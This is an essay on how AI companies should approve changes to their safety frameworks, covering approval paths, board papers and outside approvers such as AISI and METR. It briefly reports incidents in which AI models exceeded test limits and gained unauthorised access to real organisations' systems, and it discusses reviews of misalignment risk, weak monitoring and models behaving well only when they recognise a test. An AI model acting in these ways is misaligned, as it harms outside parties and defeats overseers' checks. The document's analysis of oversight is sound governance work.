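Companies often weaken one part of a framework while strengthening another. The approver should see the improvements, but the improvements shouldn't affect who has to approve the change.

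The best reason to doubt this is that Williams and Freund changed their minds about version 3.0. If the additions do "help compensate" for the lost pause commitment, judging the loss alone misrepresents the revision. A company might also stop offering improvements if it got no credit for them.

But this is a reason to approve the change, not to skip the approval, and the company can present it to the approver. Williams and Freund still worry that the new reports rely largely on the company's own account, and that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the additions that were meant to make up for them.

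A company can also remove an improvement later. It could add a report in March to justify removing a safeguard, then drop the report in September because it took too much work. The September edit would get a "yes" to question 6 and might need only advance notice. An approver who accepts this kind of trade should make the improvement a condition, so that removing it later requires the same approval as the original edit.

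The nuclear emergency rule applies to each planning function separately, so better evacuation presumably wouldn't make up for a worse alarm, but a new alarm that worked as well as the old one would be acceptable. The safeguards row likewise treats replacing a safeguard differently from improving something else. If a company replaces one identity check with another that stops at least as many impostors, the edit can move down to board approval. If it removes the check and hires more staff to look for stolen models, the edit stays on the outside approval path, however useful the new staff are.

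### Let strengthening edits take effect at once

If all eight answers are "no", the edit only strengthens the framework. It should take effect immediately and go in the log, unless an incident prompted it and the urgent route applies.

A change that makes the framework stricter can still cause problems. A filter that blocks more questions about viruses may also block vaccine researchers, and none of the eight questions covers that. A company might also promise more than it can deliver and later have to break the promise or ask permission to withdraw it. A waiting period would give outsiders a chance to point out these problems.

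In most cases, though, the company can fix them afterwards. It can give the researchers access within days of their complaint, whereas it might never recover from a theft that happened while a new security measure was waiting for comments. Overpromising is harder to fix, because removing the promise later will count as a reduction. A company that isn't sure it can keep a new safeguard could introduce it as a trial, with the end date published in the original text so that ending it doesn't require a new edit. Each safeguard should get only one trial, or companies would have little reason to make anything permanent.

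Edits that move authority don't qualify, even when they look like improvements. For example, version 3.2 gave the Trust power to approve external reviewers. According to the table, that edit would need advance notice because it moved power to a more independent body. Waiting a month would have done little harm, and outsiders could have asked whether the Trust had the time and expertise for the job.

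### Never relax the procedure for changing the procedure

Without special treatment for question 8, a company could avoid the whole scheme in two steps, each following the rules in force at the time. It would first persuade its board to move safeguard reductions to the periodic log, then reduce a safeguard and log the reduction.

The change to the procedure should need outside approval, as should every edit like it, because it affects all later edits. The four tests alone would require only board approval, because they are applied to one edit at a time and this one does no harm until somebody makes a second bad edit. This requirement for outside approval covers changes to the table, the eight questions, the list of safe edits, the numerical allowances and the choice of overseer. Correcting a typing error in these documents doesn't change a rule, so the answer to question 8 is "no" and the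 correction can go in the log.

The rule applies to tightening as well. A company might tighten its rules by requiring a unanimous board vote for every future change to a threshold, but a single director could then block the correction of a threshold that was set too high. The company can still be more careful than its rules require while it waits for approval. If it wants a notice period of 60 days instead of 30, it can start giving 60 days' notice immediately, and it needs approval only to make the longer period binding.

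The first version of the table will probably put some edits on the wrong path, and this rule makes such mistakes slow to correct. A scheduled review after the first year would help, because the board and the outside approver could then deal with all the proposed corrections together.

An outside approver also has a conflict of interest when an edit would reduce its own powers. It may be reluctant to approve the edit even if it has used those powers badly, so its named substitute should decide these cases. The substitute may sympathise with a body like itself, but letting the company decide would be worse.

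### Two paths or a points score

A developer could do without most of this. The Code of Federal Regulations has only two basic outcomes for changes to nuclear programmes, approval beforehand or a report. An AI developer could similarly send any edit with a "yes" or an "unclear" to the board and log everything else. Staff would have one rule to learn, and nobody would argue about whether an edit should move up or down.

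This would suit a company that revises its framework once a year or less, or one that hasn't yet found an outside body able to approve changes. It would also be a sensible first step for Anthropic, because it would relieve the board of routine edits.

If every "yes" goes to the board, the company alone decides whether to raise its own danger thresholds, but sending every "yes" to an outside body would make that body review changes to internal meeting schedules. Neither option suits a company that makes both kinds of change several times a year, so it should use four paths.

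A points score would allow finer distinctions. Suppose the checker gives each edit 0 to 3 points on each of the four tests, with more points for edits that are more severe, harder to undo, less visible to outsiders or more commercially beneficial. An edit needs outside approval if it totals 7 or more, board approval if it totals 4 to 6, and advance notice if it totals 2 or 3. Anything lower goes in the log. The following two edits are invented examples.

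| Edit | Severity | Can't undo | Outsiders can't notice | Company gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing models before publishing their weights free of charge | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Stop publishing a minor statistic about failed tests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

With the points added together, the company would need outside approval to hide the statistic but only board approval to publish untested models that anyone could copy. Adding lets high visibility offset irreversible harm, even though outsiders who notice a dangerous model can't remove it from other people's computers. Multiplying the points is no better, because a single zero would send the edit on untested models to the log. The proposed table requires outside approval for that edit, because models could go into use before their tests finish, and only advance notice for hiding the statistic.

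Scores are also easy to adjust. An author who wants to avoid outside approval can argue that the severity is 2 instead of 3, and nobody can prove otherwise. This is less of a problem for European banks, because their supervisors measure a change to a risk model by its effect on a quantity that every bank already calculates.

Scoring would work better for ordering the work within a path. An overseer with 20 notices to read a month could use the points to decide which to read first. If a score were wrong, the overseer might read that notice later but could still stop the edit. If developers collect enough records of past edits and their consequences, they could check whether high scores predict trouble. If so, scores might deserve a larger role in choosing the path.

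## Decide what the board must sign

Both approval paths require the board's agreement, and one requires no one else's. Directors can bind a company to a rule and order its chief executive to follow it, which a safety team or an outside critic can't do. But their signature adds little if they couldn't realistically refuse or don't understand what they are signing.

OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that a legal power can be hard to use. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about AI safety, so the episode didn't test a safety decision. But it suggests that directors whose main power is to dismiss the chief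 executive will rarely use it over one edit to a framework. If the edit needs their vote to take effect, they can reject it without dismissing the chief executive.

### Being told, being consulted, approving and holding a veto

Suppose managers want to edit the framework so that one employee, instead of two, authorises each copy of a model. They could involve another body in four ways. They could just tell it about the edit, perhaps afterwards. They could consult it first but remain free to ignore its opinion. They could require its approval, in which case the edit waits until the body agrees. Or they could give it a veto, in which case the edit goes ahead unless the body objects.

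| The body's role | If it objects | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Told | The edit goes ahead. | The edit goes ahead. |
| Consulted | The edit can still go ahead. | The edit can go ahead. |
| Approves | The edit stops. | The edit waits. |
| Holds a veto | The edit stops. | The edit goes ahead. |

Requiring the board's approval differs from giving it a veto only when the board does nothing, because a change then fails if it needs approval but goes ahead if the board can only veto it. This difference matters because busy directors often do nothing. A deemed-approval rule, which treats silence as approval, turns an approval requirement into a veto. A veto is also useless if the board hears about the change too late to block it.

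By this test, only one of the four bodies in the table below that oversee Anthropic and OpenAI has to approve changes to a framework.

| Body | Role when the framework changes | Strongest related power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Approves every change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Supervises management |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consulted | Elects and removes most of the directors |
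| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Told | Can halt the release of a model |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Told of material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework | Oversees systemic risk for EU purposes |

The last column matters because a body that is only told about an edit may have other ways to act on it.

### OpenAI's committee can halt a release but may hear of an edit too late

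The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company. It holds 26% of the company's shares. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 lets the Foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

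Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring at the same time and announced similar conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. Another requires that the attorney general receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Taking powers away from the committee would probably count as such a change, but raising a danger threshold probably wouldn't, so the state might not hear about a raised threshold beforehand.

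The committee's authority over safety procedures could work much like a veto. If OpenAI deleted a safeguard from its framework, the committee could presumably order the company to keep using it. But OpenAI's rules don't ensure that the committee learns of the deletion in time.

OpenAI could fix this by sending the committee every edit with a "yes" or "unclear" finding before the edit takes effect. For edits on the approval paths, OpenAI should also wait for the committee's answer. The committee would then use its existing legal authority before any model is released under the weaker rule.

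It is harder to judge how independent the committee would be. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of them that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

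It is harder for a company to cancel an agreement with a state than to amend its own policy, but it can ask for new terms. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

The Irish board has a narrower role. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice, and its directors, as OpenAI puts it, "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. They therefore have their own legal reason to question an edit that might breach the Code. But as directors of a subsidiary, they would probably struggle to resist the parent company for long. Their signature would be a useful legal check on edits that affect Europe, but it shouldn't replace the committee's.

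### What Anthropic's offering papers reveal about the Trust

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it had to describe in detail who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Through a special class of shares, the Trust generally elects and removes four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

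Before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described a trust that could block major decisions under undisclosed terms. The prospectus suggests that the Trust has less direct power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies in the prospectus that the Trust has authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust works mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

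That makes the choice of directors important, and a vacancy may remove a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by loops based on a study of the company's charter before the offering, found that one of the four board seats the Trust fills was vacant. The director who had held it resigned in May, and the Trust still hadn't named a replacement by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. If they had split evenly on an edit to the framework, the chief executive would have had the casting vote, barring a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive is also one of the two people who propose such edits.

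An edit to an approval path should need a majority of the directors who don't work for the company, as well as the board's ordinary majority. Anthropic had four such directors in early October, so at least three would have had to agree. Under the ordinary rule, the chief executive, the president and one other director could have won a tied vote.

### Is the Trust a weak check?

A stronger criticism of the Trust than the vacant seat is that it can't stop an edit directly. If the board approved an edit over the Trust's objections, the Trust could replace directors and hope the new ones reversed the decision, but by then a model might already be in use under the weaker rule. Replacing directors over a testing schedule would also seem out of proportion, so the threat may not worry anyone.

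Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Recent appointments give this second view some support. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, was joining, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported another appointment in October. The chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. A physicist may be good at spotting weak evidence and an economist weak incentives, but neither background prepares a trustee to judge whether a new test for bioweapons skills is as demanding as the old one.

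Few outsiders could force the trustees to do better. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. A tenth of that is $150 billion, although the stake required would be smaller because shares without votes don't count. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but an outsider would most likely be complaining about one of them.

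The best reply is that the Trust has gained powers over outside reviews of risk reports since April 2026. Anthropic notes that version 3.2 of the policy also made regular briefings for the trustees a formal requirement. Trustees who can't judge a bioweapons test can now get an opinion from somebody who can, which answers much of the complaint about expertise. The briefings make it less likely that the Trust will learn of a problem too late.

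But the powers over outside review apply to risk reports, not to edits that change the rules. Anthropic should let the Trust request an outside review of a proposed edit too, and the board should wait for the review before voting. The Trust would still only be consulted, but it could make sure the directors had independent evidence. Even then, the Trust shouldn't count as the outside body on the outside approval path as long as the founders and employees may be able to overrule it.

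### Why the board should still sign

Despite these weaknesses, skipping the board and relying on outsiders would be a mistake, partly because directors are allowed to see more. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's models have had to leave most of their best evidence out of their published reports to protect commercial secrets. A director can read the full test results, the security plans and the launch schedule, and can ask the staff about them on the same day.

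Boards can also act quickly, since directors can meet by telephone in an emergency. And if an edit they approved turns out badly, they can't say somebody else made the decision.

The arguments against relying on the board alone are just as serious. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The law allows them to put safety first but doesn't specify how much profit to give up for it. In explaining why it created the Trust, Anthropic acknowledges that being a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself make its directors accountable to the public. The Delaware conditions give OpenAI's directors a clearer duty on safety matters, but the directors still have to decide what counts as a safety matter.

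Expertise is scarce on boards as well. In October 2026, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about approving changes to dangerous products from running a drug company. But neither member comes from AI safety research, and both have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain what a changed evaluation would miss.

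This dependence on management is probably the most practical problem. Even honest managers leave things out of a summary, as Anthropic did in its shorter account of version 3.1. Better directors would help, and so would better board papers and advice from someone who doesn't report to the managers who want the change.

### Expert advice that the board has to answer

British nuclear operators have faced the same shortage of expertise. Under condition 13 of the standard nuclear site licence, an operator must set up a nuclear safety committee and refer certain safety matters to it for advice. At least one member must be independent of the operator's operations. The operator can reject the advice, but it must tell the regulator as soon as practicable that it intends to, and explain why.

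This leaves the decision with the people legally responsible for the plant. It also makes ignoring the experts uncomfortable, because the operator has to defend its reasons to somebody who understands them and can intervene. The committee is only consulted, but the duty to report a rejection gives its advice more weight than consultation usually carries.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI doesn't clearly require managers to tell the Foundation's committee when they reject that advice. Requiring them to do so before the change takes effect would add almost no work.

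A full version for AI developers would need more independence, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. A developer could nominate about five experts, mostly from outside the company, who between them understand model evaluations, computer security and biological weapons. The Trust or the Foundation's committee would have to approve each appointment. The experts would advise the board on every edit that needs its approval. If the board rejected their advice, it would tell the body that approved their appointment and publish its reasons with the edit. The outside body would also receive the experts' advice on any edit on the outside approval path.

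Neither the Trust nor the Foundation's committee is a regulator, so a rejection wouldn't have the same consequences as in Britain. The experts might also soften their advice to avoid a public quarrel, especially if they wanted the company to appoint them again. Fixed terms that the company can't renew would reduce that temptation. Some boards would still reject good advice and give a poor reason, but other people could then see and criticise the reason.

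### What the board paper should contain

Before voting, directors need a paper that lets them check management's account of the edit. It can include details that a public notice has to leave out, such as the names and test results of unreleased models. In the invented example below, the company wants to test its released models less often, a change that gets a "yes" to question 3 and needs board approval.

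| Part of the paper | Example |
|---|---|
| Marked-up text | "We will retest every released model every ~~three~~ **six** months." |
| Findings | Question 3: yes, because tests become rarer. All others: no, with a reason for each. |
| Management's reason | Each round takes five weeks, so the team has little time to develop better tests. |
| Models affected | Model A's next test moves from 1 June to 1 September. In March it scored just below the threshold for cyberattacks. Model B scored far below it. |
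| Experts' advice | Accept the edit for Model B only. Keep testing any model near a threshold every three months. |
| Dissenting views | Two testers say that new tools can make an old model much more capable within weeks. They want a new test whenever the company releases such a tool. |
| Cost of refusing | Two more testers, or a delay of three months to the new tests |
| Decision requested | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse |

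The marked-up text comes first because directors should read the edit before any explanation of it. If the edit changes a definition, the paper should also reproduce every rule that uses the defined term. For a complete rewrite, the paper should instead list each old duty beside its replacement, leaving a blank where a duty has no replacement.

In the example, the row on models changes the decision because it shows that Model A was already close to a threshold in March. The edit would leave that model untested for another three months. For Model B, testing twice a year instead of four times is probably a reasonable trade for better tests. Even a director who doesn't understand the tests can ask why both models should follow the same schedule. The row would also show any plan to launch a model soon after the edit took effect, which would be a good reason to ask who wants the edit and why now.

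Managers shouldn't choose which objections the board sees. The person who checked the screening answers should invite comments from the staff who would apply the new rule, and attach the comments in full, without names if the staff prefer. In February 2026 Anthropic widened its channels for reporting breaches of its policy and gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations. Those channels may not suit an engineer who thinks a proposed edit is lawful and properly drafted but unwise, so staff need a separate invitation to comment.

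The row on costs adapts a suggestion from Sharma, who thinks boards should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The model would cover computing bills, promises to customers, cash and staff pay. If a delay would cause a financial crisis, the board can't really refuse the launch, and it should find that out before it has to decide. Most edits to a framework will involve much smaller sums. Two extra testers are a small expense for a company of this size, and a director who sees the figure may ask why anyone proposed the edit.

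Directors should get the paper about a week before they vote, except on the urgent route. The Trust or the Foundation's committee should get it the same day the directors do. The board should vote on each edit separately unless two edits depend on each other. If one vote covered a whole revision, directors who wanted the improvements would have to accept the reductions too. In the example, separate votes would let directors approve the six-month schedule for models far from any threshold and keep the old schedule for Model A.

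The company should then publish the result with the edit, including whether the vote was unanimous and whether the board rejected any expert advice. Sharma argues that a company should record who overrode a safeguard, and why, before a release, so that the chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later, and the same order makes sense for edits. The annual public benefit report that Anthropic (2026) introduced closes with commentary from the Trust, where the trustees could list the edits they objected to and how the board responded.

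## Decide when the signature must come from outside: government institutes and independent auditors

Directors can see all of a company's evidence, but they also answer to shareholders who gain when a model ships early. Some changes to the framework therefore also need an outside body's approval before they take effect. These are mainly changes that raise a danger threshold, reduce a safeguard, narrow the framework's coverage or alter the rules for revising it.

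The outside body needs enough power that the company can't ignore a refusal, and enough expertise to understand the proposed change. It also has to see confidential test results, gain nothing from the launch, and answer within weeks. No existing body meets all of these conditions.

| Body | Can it legally refuse an edit? | Technical skill | Access to confidential facts | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
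| UK AI Security Institute | No | Runs its own tests of advanced models | By agreement with developers | No commercial stake, but needs developers' cooperation | No deadline |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Tests models for national security risks | By agreement with developers | In a department that also promotes American industry | No deadline |
| EU AI Office | No, but it can act afterwards | Uses some outside help | Can demand documents | Doesn't need developers' consent | No deadline |
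| New York's new office | No, but the state can fine developers | Its department knows cybersecurity | Gets confidential risk summaries | Developers must fund it | Law applies from 2027 |
| METR | No | Specialises in testing dangerous abilities | Close to an employee's at Anthropic | A nonprofit with social ties to AI companies' staff | Weeks or months |

### What governments can do now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked an institute's answer could stop cooperating. Neither institute can stop a company from changing its framework.

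The EU AI Office has more power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company weakened its framework, the office could investigate whether the company still complied with the Act, but the change would normally have taken effect by then.

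New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services under the amended RAISE Act. According to the law firm DWT's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they agree another schedule. Fines for missing or inaccurate reports start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations.

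The department can write rules to implement the law, a power California's agency largely lacks. It might use this power to specify what counts as a material change to a framework. A rule requiring approval before a change would be harder to defend, since the law gives developers 30 days to publish a change. The office could also lose its powers. DWT expects the New York law could be a prime target for federal efforts to override state AI rules.

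Congress could give the federal government a larger role. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on the Frontier Act, a federal proposal. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Even if blocking a model were easier, the government would do it when that model looked dangerous, and a bad change to a safety framework may do its damage several models later.

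### Government testers make mistakes too

AISI already has some of the access an approver would need. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's test of the company's Mythos 5 model with its cyber safeguards off. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected, as was then AISI's normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

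AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August 2026 and no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. That is roughly how an outside approver should behave after an error. But if a developer now proposed a change to how outside testers must isolate its models, AISI's named substitute should decide it, because the new rule might restrict AISI's own work or imply that its old practice was careless.

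Private testers have had similar trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had wrongly told the model it had no internet access. Whoever approves edits to a framework should have to meet its rules for handling models.

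### Checking the procedure and judging the change

Suppose a company replaces its test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. An auditor could check that somebody other than the author answered the screening questions, that directors received their paper a week before the vote, and that nobody relied on the new test before the approvals arrived. The auditor would need the company's records and perhaps a few days, but no knowledge of biology.

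Deciding whether the new test is as demanding as the old one is much harder. A biologist would want both tests, the results for several models and probably the chance to rerun the tests. A company could follow the procedure perfectly and still adopt a useless test.

Anthropic's annual compliance review covers only procedure, while external reviewers of its risk reports assess the company's reasoning. The annual review could easily cover the screening procedure too, but a clean result should never count as outside approval of an edit. It would also usually arrive months after the edit took effect.

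Either kind of check could miss that a safeguard isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't cover those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. If the company had proposed replacing the filters during that time, an approver who relied on the framework's text would have compared the new safeguard with one that was partly switched off. The outside body should therefore test a sample of the old safeguard's use before approving a replacement.

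Some statements are also too vague for anyone to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too high-level to verify or disprove cleanly, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young, but the argument also applies to framework edits. An auditor can't confirm that a new safeguard is "equally robust" until the company specifies which attacks it should stop and how often. An outside approver should be able to return such an edit for rewording without deciding whether it is dangerous.

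### METR's October review as a test of outside judgement

On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". METR's review of the section on this risk appeared on 20 October. The review is a useful test of outside judgement because the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of the support for it.

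Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and say they began it before Anthropic gave METR the wider access it announced on 15 October. After the company commented, they changed some wording and improved a method, but did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, which they attributed more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment confidently, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some nonpublic examples also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

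The reviewers had only the report, so they couldn't compare its statements with the company's logs or test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had given METR more for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR still had to take many answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work if a developer tried to game the review.

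Giving an outside auditor access to raw records can reveal more than a report does, and a company may find its own errors while preparing those records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for unauthorised access and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

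The October review shows why an approver should record separately whether it accepts an edit and whether the company's evidence supports it. If METR had been asked to approve weaker monitoring on this evidence, low risk would have been a poor reason to agree, because the risk was low mainly for reasons other than the monitoring. The review also shows why an approval that rests on a model's limited abilities should expire when the company has a much more capable model.

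Speed is less certain. METR's review came out 67 days after Anthropic published its report, but those dates don't show how long METR worked on it. A developer that had to wait that long for every outside approval would have a strong reason to avoid seeking one. Most edits are much smaller than a risk report, so 30 days should normally be enough for an evaluator that already knows the company.

### Wider access, and what the public loses

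Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data or details of model architecture, but METR may comment publicly on whether a removal was justified.

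These terms don't seem to govern everything METR has published since. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment of its research pace, and did so heavily. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An approver of edits could publish a similar table with each decision, so outsiders would at least know what kind of evidence it used.

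More access sharpened METR's disagreement with Anthropic. METR had seen a private version of the August report and extensive internal data when it questioned whether the July models were still below the threshold for automated research. In May, with less information, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its case on the same subject. Even with the extra data, METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. An approver in that position should answer "unclear" and leave the old rule in force.

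### Anthropic's terms for external reviewers

Anthropic already has written conditions for the outsiders who review its risk reports. They must know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the review or anyone above them in the organisation. These people also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, which includes family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

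Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are reasonable. They may publish criticism of the report or the company's conduct as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

These terms suit a critic, but an approver would need a few more. The company would have to wait for the approver's answer, which it doesn't have to do for a risk report. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust review a report, and may require this later. It should require this from the start for edits that need outside approval, so that directors can read the outsider's reasons before they vote.

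Reviews should also start automatically. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't. The trustees may have had good reasons, especially as METR was already looking at parts of the report. Still, busy people can easily leave an optional power unused, and the review of a "yes" finding on a safeguard shouldn't depend on a trustee remembering to ask for it.

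The conditions on personal relationships may not go far enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

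The last complaint is the most serious, because an approver that the company can dismiss after a refusal is a weak check, whatever its friendships or staffing. Friendships are hard to avoid in a small field, and somebody with no contacts in it would probably know too little about the tests. Six researchers could plausibly handle a few edits a month, although they also have risk assessments to write.

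### Match the outside body to the finding

No single outside body is suited to approving every change. A government specialist in computer security may know how foreign spies steal models but have little to say about whether a board committee should lose a power. The following assignments are proposals, and none of the bodies named has agreed to them.

| Finding | Outside approver | Reason |
|---|---|---|
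| 1. A higher or narrower threshold for weapons or cyberattacks | AISI or CAISI | Staff with security clearance can compare the threshold with secret information about real threats. |
| 1. A higher or narrower threshold for automated AI research | A specialist evaluator such as METR | The evaluator can examine the company's internal data on the pace of research. |
| 2. Weaker protection against theft of a model | AISI or CAISI | Details of the defences would help a thief, so few people should see them. |
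| 2. Weaker filters against misuse | A specialist evaluator in that field | The evaluator can attack the old and new filters and compare the results. |
| 3. Weaker tests, if a model could go into use before they finish | A specialist evaluator | The evaluator can run both tests on the same model. |
| 4. Authority moved from an overseer to management, or to someone responsible for sales or launch dates | A body with an enforceable right to refuse | The question is mainly about power and needs little technical skill. |
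| 5. Fewer models, risks or activities covered | Whoever would approve a weaker safeguard for what the edit removes | Removing a risk from the framework also removes its safeguards. |
| 7. A weaker duty to stop, delay or restrict a model | A body with an enforceable right to refuse, advised by an evaluator | The company will most want to drop the duty when keeping it is expensive. |
| 8. Different rules for revising the framework | A body with an enforceable right to refuse | The edit could otherwise remove every other approver. |

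For biological risks, SecureBio could be the specialist evaluator or the substitute for a government institute, since it already works with Anthropic. When one edit gets a "yes" on several of these rows, the approvers should review their own parts at the same time, so that the edit waits only for the slowest approver.

Security findings go to governments partly because small evaluators are tempting targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. It also separates information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, according to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about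 an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are probably adequate for many test results, but a full plan of how a company guards its models would be worth much more to a hostile state.

Some of the bodies on the list also work together. METR is a partner of AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office. This may improve their work, but if METR and a government give a company the same answer, the company should check whether the government relied on METR's analysis before counting the answers as two independent opinions.

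Finding a body with an enforceable right to refuse is the hardest part. OpenAI has a partial solution in its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It must already submit some matters under those agreements, and the attorneys general could ask it to submit changes to its revision rules as well. Their lawyers don't need to understand how a model works to tell whether an edit removes an approver. The attorneys general may not want the extra duty, though. Anthropic has no equivalent agreement on its framework, but it could give the right of refusal to a professional trustee, such as a trust company that gets no other business from Anthropic.

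### Who takes the blame, who pays and which country decides

An institute that approves a change may later be reluctant to admit that the change was a mistake. It might also refuse almost everything, because the public will blame it for a disaster but never notice a useful test it delayed. AISI's report on its own failed test is some evidence that a government body can admit fault, but AISI had not approved anything in that case.

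The approval should therefore be narrow. The approver should write "we accept this replacement for the old filter on current models" rather than "we certify this model," so that the company remains responsible for the model's safety. The company shouldn't be allowed to use the approval in advertising, and a different team should investigate if something goes wrong. The approver will still get some of the blame, and should, because someone who had the evidence and the power to refuse bears part of the responsibility.

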